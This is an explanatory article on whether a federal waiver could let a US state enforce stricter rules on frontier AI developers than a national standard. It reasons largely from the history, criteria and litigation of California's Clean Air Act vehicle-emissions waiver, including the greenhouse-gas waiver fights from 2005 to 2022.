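# Waivers that would let a state exceed a federal AI standard

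## What a waiver is, and why it is discussed for AI

In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can regulate the companies that build artificial intelligence. When Congress writes a national rule, it can leave state rules on the same subject in place or override them. It can also override them in general but let a federal official permit a particular state to enforce a stricter rule of its own. This permission is called a waiver. The best-known example is California's permission to set its own pollution limits for new cars. Federal agencies can grant similar permissions for household appliances, medical devices and chemicals, which some of the statutes call exemptions.

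Congress has created no such waiver for AI. The idea mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which legislators usually define by the computing power used to train them. A small number of companies, the frontier developers, train these models and offer them in every state. That makes a single national rule attractive, but it also means a weak one would leave every state exposed in the same way.

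### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the supremacy clause of the US Constitution, which makes valid federal law binding on every state. A preempted state law may remain unrepealed, but nobody can enforce it.

Congress can displace state law by saying so in a statute. When it deregulated air travel in 1978, it barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Where a statute has no such clause, courts can still infer that it displaces state law. They do so when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the federal one, or when federal regulation is so thorough that it fills the field. In either case, the displaced area tends to cover much less than the whole technology. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, points out that the 1978 airline law did not touch state rules on damaged luggage, airport zoning or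 the licensing of pilots. Courts have likewise held that federal law displaces state rules on the construction and operation of nuclear power plants, while many other state laws about those plants survive.

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews a century of new technologies and finds that Congress preempted state law mostly to keep conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for the whole country, or to draw on expertise that only the federal government had. In nearly every case, Congress replaced the state rules with a federal one. There is also a constitutional reason to do so, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there.

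### One state rule under a floor and under a ceiling

Suppose that federal law obliges every frontier developer to publish a safety plan but does not oblige anyone to check it. One state wants more. Its legislature requires any developer that offers a model to the state's residents to hire an outside auditor, who must report each year on whether the company follows its plan. (Both laws are invented.)

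If the federal law is a floor, meaning a national minimum that states may exceed without permission, the state's audit rule takes effect. The developer must publish its plan under federal law and hire the auditor under state law. A second state could require two auditors, and a third could add nothing to the federal minimum. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, supports this arrangement, arguing that nobody yet knows the best way to regulate AI and that trying several approaches at once is more likely to reveal it.

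A floor is easy to apply when a state adds a duty that federal law lacks, but harder when both laws regulate the same thing differently. If federal law required a yearly audit with limited access to company records, and a state required one every two years with full access, it would be unclear which law was stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises this question about a floor now under discussion in the House. Unless Congress names someone to decide which law is stricter, judges will decide case by case.

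If the same federal law were a ceiling, a national standard that states may not exceed, the developer could refuse to hire the auditor. If the state tried to fine it, the developer would win by arguing that federal law preempts the state's requirement, or it would sue first and obtain a court order blocking enforcement. The state's residents would get only the published plan, even if their legislature strongly favored audits.

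A ceiling can be high or low, though. Fu and Phillips-Robins recall the fight over nutrition labels on food, in which state leaders feared that preemption would leave consumers with weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress instead wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. If the invented federal law had itself required a rigorous audit, the state in the example would have lost very little. People who object to ceilings are usually objecting to low ones, or to ones that Congress fails to raise as a technology changes.

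### The waiver as a third arrangement

Under a waiver system, the federal ceiling applies unless a federal official lifts it for a particular state. The state legislature can pass its audit law, but the state cannot enforce it without a waiver. To get one, the state sends the law and supporting evidence to a federal agency, which typically invites comment from companies and the public. The agency then measures the law against the waiver criteria, the tests in the federal statute for whether a waiver must, may or cannot be granted. If the official grants the waiver, developers must comply with the state's law. The losing side can usually ask a court to review the decision.

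A waiver lifts the federal ceiling only for the audit rule in that one state. The ceiling stays in place for the other forty-nine states, and the same state has to apply again if it later wants the power to halt a dangerous model.

A waiver can keep the number of standards small while still letting one state try a stricter rule. Car pollution rules are an example. In Fu and Phillips-Robins's account, manufacturers learned that they could live with two standards, California's and a national one, but not more. A waiver also lets the line between state and federal authority move without a new Act of Congress. That should appeal to anyone persuaded by Bullock, who argues that no legislature can draw the line correctly in a technology's early years and that it has always shifted by stages.

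The drawback of a waiver system is that an elected legislature needs a federal official's consent. Alvarez raised this concern about a different proposal, a freeze on state AI laws that only the federal government could enforce. She warned that states would in practice have to clear their laws with Washington beforehand, and that a change of administration could put previously lawful measures in jeopardy. A waiver system makes that clearance formal, and it improves on the freeze only to the extent that the statute limits the official's discretion.

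### What a waiver law has to settle

Two statutes can both provide for waivers and work very differently, depending on how the drafters answer the following questions.

- Who may apply? Congress can name a single state, as it did with California and car pollution, or open the process to all fifty. A single applicant keeps the number of rulebooks down but gives one legislature unusual influence.

- Who decides? The choice might fall to an agency head who serves at the president's pleasure or to a more independent body. Competence matters as well as independence. At a Washington panel on 1 December 2026, which Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported, the privacy advocate Alan Butler questioned whether existing agencies had the expertise to oversee AI at all.

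- By what test? If the test is whether audits make developers safer, the state needs evidence about audits. If it is whether the state faces a danger that other states do not, the state needs evidence about itself, and a perfectly good audit rule could fail.

- Who bears the burden of proof? Either the state must show that its rule meets the criteria, or the official (or an objecting company) must show that it does not. Evidence about a new kind of audit will be thin, so this choice may settle the outcome by itself.

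- How fast must the decision come? A statute with no deadline lets an official refuse by doing nothing. One with a deadline has to specify whether silence means yes or no. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the same panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". He was objecting to a proposed three-year period of preemption, but a slow waiver process would have much the same effect on a state.

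- May other states follow? Follow-on adoption is the right of other states to copy a rule for which one state has obtained a waiver. More than a dozen states have adopted California's vehicle standards, according to Alvarez. With that right, one successful application can produce a second national standard. Without it, every interested state must make its own case.

- Can anyone take the grant back? A company that has hired auditors and rearranged its work around them has a stake in the answer, and so does the state. The issue here is durability, meaning how well a waiver survives changes of president, Congress and court.

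A waiver's usefulness to a state depends on the test for granting it, the deadline for deciding and the rules for cancelling it, taken together. A state that meets a generous test can still wait indefinitely if the official has no deadline, and it can soon lose its waiver if the next administration can cancel it as quickly as it was granted.

### Two other kinds of waiver

American law also uses the word "waiver" for at least two other things, one of which is part of the AI debate. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let a company that uses or develops AI request an exemption from a federal regulation that stood in its way. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, the agency responsible for the regulation would review the request, considering among other things the company's plans to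 mitigate foreseeable risks. A company that was refused could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would make the final decision. Tech Policy Press reported that a waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, so a company might operate under one for a decade. AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and bills, still listed the bill as proposed when the text was collected in February 2026.

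Cruz's waiver would reduce a company's duties by exempting it from a federal rule, whereas a waiver from preemption adds to them by letting a state impose a rule of its own, so a politician could consistently support either one and oppose the other.

The other use of the word comes from Medicaid, the health-insurance programme for people on low incomes, which the federal government and the states fund jointly. A state that takes the federal money must run its programme on federal terms. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can excuse it from some of those terms, often so it can try a different way of providing coverage. This changes the conditions of a grant rather than reviving a state law that federal law has displaced. A state can also, in principle, give up the money and the conditions together, whereas no state can opt out of a federal ceiling.

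### Why the question arises for AI

Congress has never passed a general AI law, but states enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, according to a trade association's count that appears in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The most ambitious attempt to stop them was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans attached to a budget bill that year. It would have blocked most state rules without setting a federal standard that a waiver could let states exceed. Its sponsors added exceptions, tied it to federal broadband money and at one point cut it to five years in a compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Alvarez, who was critical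 of the measure, attributed its defeat to poor drafting and the constraints of budget procedure, and warned that the idea would return. Bullock concluded that a later attempt would need to come with some substantive federal policy. If that policy sets a federal standard, someone will have to decide whether a state may exceed it.

President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed officials to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. He also asked his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws but exempt some subjects, including child safety. The order is not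 a statute, and it has no procedure for a state to apply to keep a stricter rule. There was still no statute a year later, when Keith (2 December 2026) described states as legislating in the absence of comprehensive federal law. The House bill closest to a national standard for frontier developers is the FRONTIER Act. Its July version would set a ceiling on new state duties in auditing and two other areas. In November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline, but not yet the full text, of a version that would set a floor instead. The invented audit rule would probably be preempted under the July version and survive under the outline. States would not need a waiver if the federal standard were a floor, but Democrats do not take over the House until January 2027, and a bill would still have to pass the Senate and go to a president who has asked for a single standard.

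## How California's vehicle-emissions waiver works

Congress faced a similar choice over car exhaust in 1967. California had regulated it for years, other states had begun to, and carmakers wanted a single national standard. Congress gave them one, with an exception for California that is now section 209(b) of the Clean Air Act.

### The 1967 compromise

According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), California's legislature in 1959 gave the state's public health director until February 1960 to determine how much exhaust pollution was compatible with public health, taking into account even the "irritation to the senses" that smog caused. In 1964 the state adopted exhaust standards for cars of the 1966 model year.

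Congress passed its first law on vehicle emissions in 1965, authorizing the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare to set national standards. The law had no preemption clause, and several states besides California began to write their own rules. Carmakers feared having to meet fifty-one sets of requirements, a figure from the D.C. Circuit's 1979 ruling on how the waiver works, *Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Judge MacKinnon, who wrote the opinion, added in a footnote that they never had to. To prevent such a patchwork, Congress barred other states from setting their own standards before the first federal standards took effect with the 1968 models.

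California's representatives told the Senate committee that they would not give up the right to set stricter limits, while the industry was "adamant" that mass production required one national standard. Senator George Murphy of California persuaded the committee to preempt every state except his. He argued that California's smog was unusually bad and that its regulators were ahead of everyone else's. The rest of the country could learn from what they tried, with California serving as "a testing agent for various types of controls".

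Fu and Phillips-Robins are right that carmakers learned to live with two standards, but in 1967 the carmakers were asking for one, and in the House they nearly obtained a much weaker waiver. The House committee agreed with them that two separately administered sets of rules would burden the industry too heavily. Under the Senate's text, the Secretary "shall" waive preemption unless he makes certain findings. The House committee kept the waiver but changed "shall" to "may" and required "a showing by California" that its standards were stricter. The change to "may" would have let the Secretary refuse the state even after it had met every condition.

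Two members of the committee, John Moss and Lionel Van Deerlin, protested that this wrongly put the burden on California. Moss took the matter to the House floor, where members debated whether the state should have to justify each of its rules to a federal official. They voted to restore the Senate's wording, and that vote helped decide a lawsuit twelve years later.

### How the statute singles out California

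Section 209(b) offers a waiver to "any State which has adopted standards (other than crankcase emission standards)" for new vehicles before 30 March 1966. A state that had regulated only fumes from the crankcase, the housing around an engine's crankshaft, did not qualify. The section does not name California, but California was the only state that qualified, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979).

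The cut-off date had already passed when Congress voted, so no other state could qualify, however bad its air became or capable its regulators were. Congress conceded at the time that "the situation may change", but it wrote no procedure for admitting a second state. When it decided ten years later to give other states a role, it had to amend the Act.

### Section 209, step by step

Under section 209(a), no state may adopt or "attempt to enforce" its own emission standard for new motor vehicles, or require its own emissions inspection or certificate before a new car's first sale or registration. The ban covers only new vehicles, so states can still regulate the use and movement of cars already on the road.

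A waiver lifts that ban for California. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which writes the state's vehicle rules, must first find that those rules are, "in the aggregate", "at least as protective" of people's health and welfare as the federal ones. The comparison covers the whole package of rules, so California may allow somewhat more of one pollutant than the federal government does if it is strict enough about another. The federal agency reviews only whether CARB's finding was reasonable.

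California then sends its rule to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which took over waiver requests from the health department in the early 1970s. EPA publishes a notice in the Federal Register, holds a public hearing if anyone wants one, and accepts written comments. Its staff analyze the request and draft a decision.

The statute gives the EPA Administrator, a presidential appointee, the power to grant waivers, but for a long time the work was fairly routine. *Clean Air Act* (2009), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that a few officials in EPA's transportation office had handled the requests for the previous fifteen years. An assistant administrator signed the decisions and generally followed the officials' recommendations.

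After the hearing, the Administrator "shall" grant the waiver unless he or she makes any of three findings, each of which requires a refusal.

**The state's finding was unreasonable.** EPA must refuse a waiver if California's determination that its standards are protective enough was "arbitrary and capricious". This means the determination had no rational basis, so one that is only debatable passes. EPA reviews the determination rather than the rule, and it may not refuse simply because it would have chosen different limits. GAO found only one case in which EPA had used this ground, a 2002 decision to reject part of a rule on equipment that captures gasoline vapor during refueling.

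EPA must refuse a waiver if California "does not need such State standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions". In 1967 those conditions were plainly the smog of southern California. The words "such State standards" could mean the particular rule in the application or the state's emissions programme as a whole. If they mean the programme, smog in Los Angeles justifies having one, and every new rule within it passes easily. But if they mean the particular rule, California has to connect each one to some condition of its own. EPA first refused a waiver on this ground in 2008, in a dispute over greenhouse gases that depended largely on which reading was correct.

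**Manufacturers cannot comply in time.** EPA must refuse if the standards and their "accompanying enforcement procedures" are "not consistent with section 202(a)" of the Act, under which EPA sets its own vehicle standards. Section 202(a) lets a federal standard take effect only after manufacturers have had time to develop the technology, with appropriate consideration for the cost of complying within that time. California's rules must meet the same condition. EPA also treats them as inconsistent if a carmaker could not satisfy the state and federal test procedures with the same test vehicle.

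Most of EPA's partial refusals rested on this third ground, and they usually delayed a rule rather than blocking it. In 1973 California requested tighter limits on light trucks, starting with the 1975 model year. EPA found that the technology for controlling hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide existed but would cost too much to install by 1975, so it let those limits start with 1976 models. For oxides of nitrogen, it found no technology that would be ready by 1975 and suggested a different limit for that year. In 1977 it granted a waiver for heavy-duty vehicles on the condition that manufacturers have the option of meeting the previous year's standard for one more year.

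Cost therefore matters mainly in deciding whether manufacturers have enough time to comply. EPA once refused a waiver for a California rule on assembly-line testing because of the rule's overall cost. It reversed itself in August 1971, accepting that it could not refuse a waiver by weighing total costs against benefits if manufacturers had enough time. The inconvenience of a second standard is not a ground for refusal either. Congress accepted that inconvenience when it created the exception.

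### Who has to prove what

The California rule behind the 1979 manufacturers' case limited the maintenance that a manufacturer could require in its written instructions. A manufacturer could schedule work on the spark plugs, for example, no more than once every 30,000 miles. CARB's staff had found that cars in everyday use polluted more than the prototypes submitted for testing, partly because owners maintained them badly. CARB wanted to reduce the risk of bad maintenance and push companies toward parts that lasted longer. The limits also affected warranties, since an owner who ignored the required maintenance could lose coverage.

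EPA granted a waiver in July 1978, and carmakers and trade groups for the parts and repair business sued. They argued that California should have to prove its rule met the statutory tests, and that EPA should have to make a positive finding that it did.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It presumed that California's rules satisfied the requirements and held that "the burden of proving otherwise is on whoever attacks them". The judges relied on the word "shall" and on the 1967 House vote. They pointed out that Congress had considered and rejected a text that put the burden on California.

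The standard of proof for opponents of a waiver depends on their objection. Opponents who argued that an enforcement procedure would make California's standards less protective needed "clear and compelling evidence". Those who argued that the technology would not be ready had to show only that this was more likely than not. The court accepted the lower standard for the technology objection because Congress had wanted to limit economic disruption in the industry. It did not set a standard of proof for every kind of waiver case, and it did not need to set one for the "compelling and extraordinary conditions" ground.

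This allocation of the burden of proof probably decided the case. CARB's staff had conceded that they could not say precisely how much pollution the maintenance limits alone would prevent. If California had carried the burden, its application might have failed because of that admission. Instead, the companies needed evidence, and on public health they could cite only four documents. One was a General Motors letter that stated, without data, the company's "belief" that the rule might weaken California's standards.

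The presumption has limits. EPA must consider all the relevant evidence from the hearing and explain its conclusion, and a court can overturn a waiver if the agency ignored proof that one of the three grounds applied.

The companies also argued that the waiver power did not cover this kind of rule. The court held that EPA can waive whatever section 209(a) preempts, which includes both standards and the means of enforcing them. It took "standard" to mean a numerical limit, such as 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Certification tests and maintenance limits are enforcement procedures. When they support a standard that already has a waiver, EPA asks only whether they would undermine the standard's protectiveness and whether manufacturers can comply in time. California does not have to show that it needs each procedure. The court observed that such a requirement would let opponents block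 almost any procedure, because no air-quality condition could justify a particular spark-plug maintenance interval.

A statute for AI would need a different way to distinguish standards from enforcement procedures. The audit rule in the earlier example contains no number, so under the 1979 definition it would look like an enforcement procedure with no standard to enforce.

The companies also complained that the rule violated their constitutional rights and would harm competition in the repair trade. The court held that EPA did not have to weigh either complaint. The companies could take their constitutional claims to a judge, and Congress had not made harm to competition a ground for refusing a waiver. EPA had no general mandate to decide whether a California rule served the public interest.

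Some of this reasoning rests on deference to EPA. The judges said they would accept the agency's interpretation of the statute unless the challengers showed it was unreasonable. In 1979 EPA was interpreting its own role narrowly, which helped California. The ruling on the burden of proof has a firmer basis because it comes from the statute's wording and the choice the House made in 1967.

In Ford's case, the same court wrote that Congress had let California "blaze its own trail with a minimum of federal oversight". Both decisions came soon after Congress had given the state more freedom.

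### What Congress changed in 1977

The 1967 text required each California standard to be stricter than the matching federal one. This became a problem in the 1970s, when California wanted a very tight limit on oxides of nitrogen, which it considered a more serious health threat than carbon monoxide. Engineers might not have been able to build a device that met both that limit and the federal limit on carbon monoxide.

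Congress solved the problem by requiring that the two sets of standards be compared as packages, hence the words "in the aggregate". California could now set a stricter standard for oxides of nitrogen and a somewhat looser one for carbon monoxide. The same amendments added the "arbitrary and capricious" ground as a check on how the state struck that balance. The House committee said it wanted to give California "the broadest possible discretion" in protecting its residents' health.

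The change created a problem for manufacturers. Before 1977, a car that met California's standards automatically met the federal ones, and some companies sold their California models across the western states or the whole country. Afterwards, a car that met California's standards could still emit more carbon monoxide than federal law allowed. Congress dealt with this by treating compliance with California's standards as compliance with the federal ones, but only for cars subject to California's standards.

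Ford wanted to keep selling cars built to California's emission standards nationwide. It gave EPA data to show that they would cost less and use less gasoline than cars built to the federal standards. EPA said it had no power to allow this, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision. California had designed its set of standards for its own air, and no federal official had examined whether they suited the rest of the country. The judges did not believe that Congress meant to let carmakers follow them nationwide in place of the federal standards.

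While California's rules were stricter than the federal ones on every point, a company could build one car to California's standard and sell it anywhere. Once California's rules could be stricter on some points and looser on others, the company might have to build two versions of the car.

### Section 177 and the states that follow

The 1977 amendments also gave the other states a way in. Under section 177 a state may enforce California's vehicle standards within its own borders if it meets these conditions:

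- It has a federally approved plan for meeting the national air-quality standards.
- Its vehicle standards are identical to California standards for which EPA has granted a waiver.
- Both California and the adopting state have given manufacturers two years' lead time.

The state does not apply to EPA or show that it faces compelling and extraordinary conditions. California's waiver does that work for everyone.

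The identity rule limits how many versions of a car a manufacturer has to make. If New York copies California's limit for a pollutant exactly, a manufacturer can sell the same car in both states, with the same engine settings and test results. If New York could make the limit 5 percent tighter, the company would have to find out which of its engines still passed, adjust and retest the others, and make sure that dealers in each state received the right one of three versions. With ten such states, it could face ten versions. Section 177 allows only two sets of standards, however many states join. The two-year rule gives companies time to change their production plans when a state switches from one set to the other.

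States that adopt California's standards give up some independence. They can adopt or decline a California rule, but they cannot adjust it to their own roads or climate, and their residents do not elect the government that wrote it. They also lose the authority to enforce the copied standard if California loses its waiver.

By April 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had accepted those terms and adopted at least some of California's standards, according to the Congressional Research Service. They do not all enforce the same standards, and the legal status of some standards is disputed in a few places, such as Virginia. CARB estimates that California and the states that follow it accounted for about 40 percent of the new cars and light trucks registered in the United States in 2023, and about a quarter of the new heavy vehicles.

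California has also influenced federal standards. The first federal emission standards borrowed heavily from the state's, as did those of 1977, so Murphy's prediction about a testing agent was at least partly right. The California Air Resources Board's *Pollution standards authorized by the California waiver* also credits the state's rules with the "check engine" light and the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases and was first required on 1975 models, though CARB is praising its own work. Congress had also ordered a 90 percent cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975, so carmakers would have needed much better exhaust controls even without California. Still, the state arguably kept up the pressure when the federal deadline slipped. When EPA gave carmakers an extra year in 1973, it proposed interim federal limits that required stronger controls on cars bound for California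 than on those for other states.

### How many waivers

Published waiver totals differ because the sources count different things. The Congressional Research Service (2008) counted at least 53 waivers since 1967. In 2009 GAO reported about 42 granted in full and nine in part, and warned that missing records made an exact count impossible. By 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported more than 100.

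That last figure includes two other kinds of decision. One is the authorization, which Congress created in 1990 for "nonroad" engines such as those in boats, forklifts and lawnmowers. The tests resemble those for a waiver, and other states may adopt the standards California is authorized to set. But Congress barred even California from setting emission standards for new locomotives and for new farm and construction engines below 175 horsepower.

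The other is the "within-the-scope" determination. When California amends a rule that already has a waiver, it can ask EPA to confirm that the existing waiver covers the new version. In December 2006, EPA decided that, for models through 2006, earlier waivers covered California's changes to its zero-emission vehicle rules. It granted a new waiver for the 2007 to 2011 models, but not for 2012 and later, because it doubted that the necessary fuel cells would be ready for commercial use by then.

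California's success rate is very high on any of these counts. The Congressional Research Service writes that EPA has granted all but one of the state's requests, refusing only the greenhouse-gas request in 2008. This slightly overstates California's success because it counts partial grants as successes. Even so, before that refusal EPA had gone forty years without turning down a whole application.

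### A routine request, and some slower ones

By the spring of 1975, California had written a new limit on the gasoline vapor that escapes from a car's fuel system, for cars from the 1977 model year, along with a test that measures the vapor inside a sealed enclosure. It applied to EPA for a waiver on 23 April. EPA announced a public hearing on 8 May and published its decision on 18 July, twelve weeks after the application. These dates come from GAO's records and the notices in EPA's *Vehicle Emissions California Waivers and Authorizations*.

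The only difficulty was lead time. EPA concluded that manufacturers could not fit the new technology to their 1977 models but could for 1978, so it refused the waiver for 1977 and granted it from 1978 onward. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit cited this decision as an example of EPA's consistent practice of leaving the burden of proof with the objectors.

A more recent case, on urban buses, took a little longer. EPA invited comments on 4 January 2013 and published its decision on 23 July.

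Nothing in section 209(b) obliges EPA to move at that speed, because it sets no deadline. The rule on vapor from refueling, which EPA refused in part, took just over five years, from July 1997 to August 2002. In January 2022 California applied for a waiver for limits on oxides of nitrogen from trucks, starting with 2024 models. EPA published its approval on 6 January 2025, after the first model year in the rule had already come and gone. (It was one of the three waivers that Congress voted to cancel a few months later.)

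The federal government never answered two other requests. In November 2023 California asked for permission to enforce rules that would move large truck fleets to zero-emission vehicles and retire older locomotives. It withdrew both requests on 13 January 2025, a week before the presidency changed hands.

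## The greenhouse-gas waiver, 2005 to 2025: refused, granted, withdrawn, restored

EPA has refused California a waiver outright only once, when the state tried to regulate a new kind of pollution, greenhouse gases from cars. In July 2002 California became the first state to pass a law limiting these emissions from new cars. The law required CARB to set standards that achieved the "maximum feasible and cost-effective reduction", starting with 2009 models. CARB adopted its standards in September 2004 and asked EPA for a waiver in December 2005. By March 2022 EPA had refused that waiver, granted it, granted a second one for later models, withdrawn part of the second and restored that part. Congress did not change the waiver criteria during this period. The presidency changed parties three times, and after each change EPA reversed its previous position.

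### The refusal of 2007–08

While the request was pending, the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), by five votes to four, that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that EPA could regulate them in new vehicles. EPA could no longer refuse California's request by arguing that carbon dioxide fell outside the Act, and had to apply the criteria in section 209(b).

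Stephen Johnson, the EPA Administrator under President George W. Bush, announced in December 2007 that he would refuse the waiver, and EPA issued its formal decision early in 2008. EPA said that California "does not need such State standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions". According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA reasoned that greenhouse gas concentrations were "basically uniform across the globe" and had no unique connection to California's "peculiar local conditions".

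Mountains and sunshine help to trap exhaust over Los Angeles and turn it into smog, so limiting exhaust from cars there cleans the local air. But carbon dioxide from the same cars spreads through the whole atmosphere. A ton emitted in Los Angeles warms Omaha as much as a ton emitted in Omaha does, so Californians get only a small share of the benefit of cutting it.

To refuse on this ground, EPA also had to drop its usual reading of the test. EPA asked whether California needed these particular standards, rather than whether the state needed its own emissions programme.

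### A grant and a bargain

In 2009, under President Barack Obama, EPA reconsidered the refusal and granted the waiver. It went back to the whole-programme question, which it called the "better approach". EPA found that California had repeatedly shown that it needed its own programme because of serious local and regional pollution, so EPA could not refuse the waiver. In effect, EPA let California limit carbon dioxide because Los Angeles had smog. EPA did not have to decide whether climate change was itself a compelling and extraordinary condition, which made it easier for a later administration to reopen the matter.

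The waiver then became part of a settlement. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2009 the Obama administration, the carmakers and California agreed to align California's greenhouse-gas limits with EPA's and with the fuel-economy standards of the Transportation Department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Under the agreement, EPA would grant California a waiver for the 2017 to 2025 models, and the carmakers would drop their lawsuit against the state's rules. California would accept any car that met the federal greenhouse-gas standards as meeting its own, so a company could build one fleet for the whole country.

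EPA granted the promised waiver in full on 9 January 2013, again asking only whether California needed its programme as a whole. The waiver covered CARB's Advanced Clean Cars rules, which tightened limits on smog-forming pollutants and greenhouse gases. The rules also required manufacturers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles, mostly electric cars, reaching about 15 percent of their fleets by the 2025 model year.

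While the bargain held, the greenhouse-gas part of the waiver probably changed little about the cars on sale, because a car that met the federal limits automatically met California's. But it allowed the state to enforce its own limits if the federal ones weakened. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, EPA confirmed its limits for the 2022 to 2025 models as "feasible, practical and appropriate". In April 2018, under President Trump, it called them "not appropriate" and said that the earlier judgment rested on outdated information. Four months later it proposed to loosen them and to take back California's waiver for greenhouse gases and zero-emission vehicles. Loosening the federal limits alone would have left California and the states that copied it free to enforce tougher ones.

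### Withdrawn in 2019, restored in 2022

EPA and NHTSA published the withdrawal together on 27 September 2019. For model years 2021 to 2025, EPA declared the 2013 waiver "invalid, null, and void" for the greenhouse-gas limits and the zero-emission quota. It kept the waiver for smog-forming pollutants. EPA had never before withdrawn a waiver.

EPA gave two grounds for withdrawing the waiver. It repeated its 2008 argument that California did not need these standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions, and it said that a separate federal law on fuel economy preempted them. The 2018 proposal had also questioned whether the standards met the lead-time test, but EPA did not base its final decision on that.

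When the withdrawal took effect in November, other states that had adopted California's rules also lost the authority to enforce them. Fourteen states and the District of Columbia had adopted the greenhouse-gas limits, and twelve of those states had also adopted the zero-emission quota. EPA added that other states could not copy a greenhouse-gas rule even if California later regained a waiver for one. It reasoned that Section 177 exists to help states meet the national air-quality standards, which cover pollutants with mainly local effects, such as ozone and soot. The section requires states to have an approved air-quality plan, which gives that reading some support, but it does not limit which pollutants the copied rules may cover.

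President Biden ordered a review on 20 January 2021, his first day in office. On 14 March 2022 EPA rescinded the withdrawal, which brought the 2013 waiver back into force. EPA's *California State Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Standards; Advanced Clean Car Program* (2022) answers each of the 2019 arguments and drops the narrow reading of section 177.

### Can a global harm be a compelling condition?

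EPA argued its position more fully in 2019 than in 2008. It read "compelling and extraordinary conditions" to mean pollution problems specific to the state, with a "particular nexus" to vehicle emissions there and to their effects on health. EPA said global warming had no such nexus. It also said California could not "need" standards that would not "meaningfully" address the problem, since cars in one state produce a small part of the world's emissions.

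In 2022 EPA rejected this reading and went back to asking whether California needed its programme as a whole. It also argued that California would pass even if EPA had to judge the particular standards. EPA reasoned that the greenhouse-gas limits and the zero-emission quota reduced smog-forming pollution too, and that California needed them to deal with the effects of climate change inside the state. In its view, the 2019 decision had ignored how greenhouse gases and smog-forming pollution interact, and had replaced the state's policy preferences with federal ones.

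The statute's text does not clearly settle this. "Such State standards" refers back to the previous sentence of section 209(b), which mentions the standards that California has judged "in the aggregate" to be protective enough. Those are the whole set of standards, which favors the 2009 and 2022 reading. But the lead-time test also uses "such State standards", and EPA has always applied that test rule by rule, as it did to the gasoline-vapor limit in 1975. A phrase repeated a line later usually keeps its meaning, so the narrow reading has some basis in the text.

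The word "need" can also support either side. Most individual smog rules improve the air only slightly, and the test does not include the word "meaningfully". If each rule had to produce a noticeable improvement by itself, California might struggle to defend many of the rules that EPA has readily approved. But EPA had a fair point in 2019 that the need for smog rules differs in kind from the need for greenhouse-gas rules. A long series of small smog rules can eventually clean up Los Angeles, while no number of California car rules could stabilize the climate without action elsewhere.

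"Extraordinary" implies a comparison, and the 1967 Congress explained the exception by saying that California's circumstances were "sufficiently different from the Nation as a whole". That explanation supports the narrow reading better than the statute does, because the enacted text does not require the conditions to have a local cause. In 2008 EPA looked at the concentration of the gases, which is about the same everywhere. But the heat, drought and fire that people suffer from vary a great deal from place to place, so a global cause can produce an extraordinary condition in one state.

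The whole-programme reading fits the statute's wording slightly better, but under it the test would rule out almost nothing. As long as Los Angeles has bad smog, California could pass with a limit on a gas that did no harm in the state. The narrow reading makes the test a real limit, but it also lets a federal official decide which of the state's problems deserve a rule, and the House voted against that kind of supervision in 1967.

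No court has decided whether greenhouse-gas standards pass the test. A court that decides this may have to choose the better reading of the statute without deferring to EPA. The D.C. Circuit was willing to accept any reasonable EPA interpretation in the 1979 manufacturers' case, but the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

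A waiver for AI could run into the same dispute. If a frontier model helped someone make a biological weapon, people in every state would be in danger, so a state that required outside audits could not claim to be at greater risk than the others. If the statute borrowed the phrase "compelling and extraordinary conditions" and an official read it as EPA did in 2019, the state would probably be refused a waiver, even if its audits worked well.

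### The second federal law

The fuel-economy argument would apply even if California met every test in the Clean Air Act. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 created the federal fuel-economy standards that NHTSA sets. While such a standard is in force, the act bars states from adopting or enforcing a law "related to fuel economy standards".

A limit on carbon dioxide from a gasoline car is closely related to fuel economy. Burning a gallon of gasoline produces about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide in any engine, so a car's emissions per mile are that amount divided by its miles per gallon. A car that gets 25 miles per gallon emits about 355 grams a mile, and one that gets 40 emits about 220. A state that limits gasoline cars to 220 grams a mile in effect requires them to get 40 miles per gallon.

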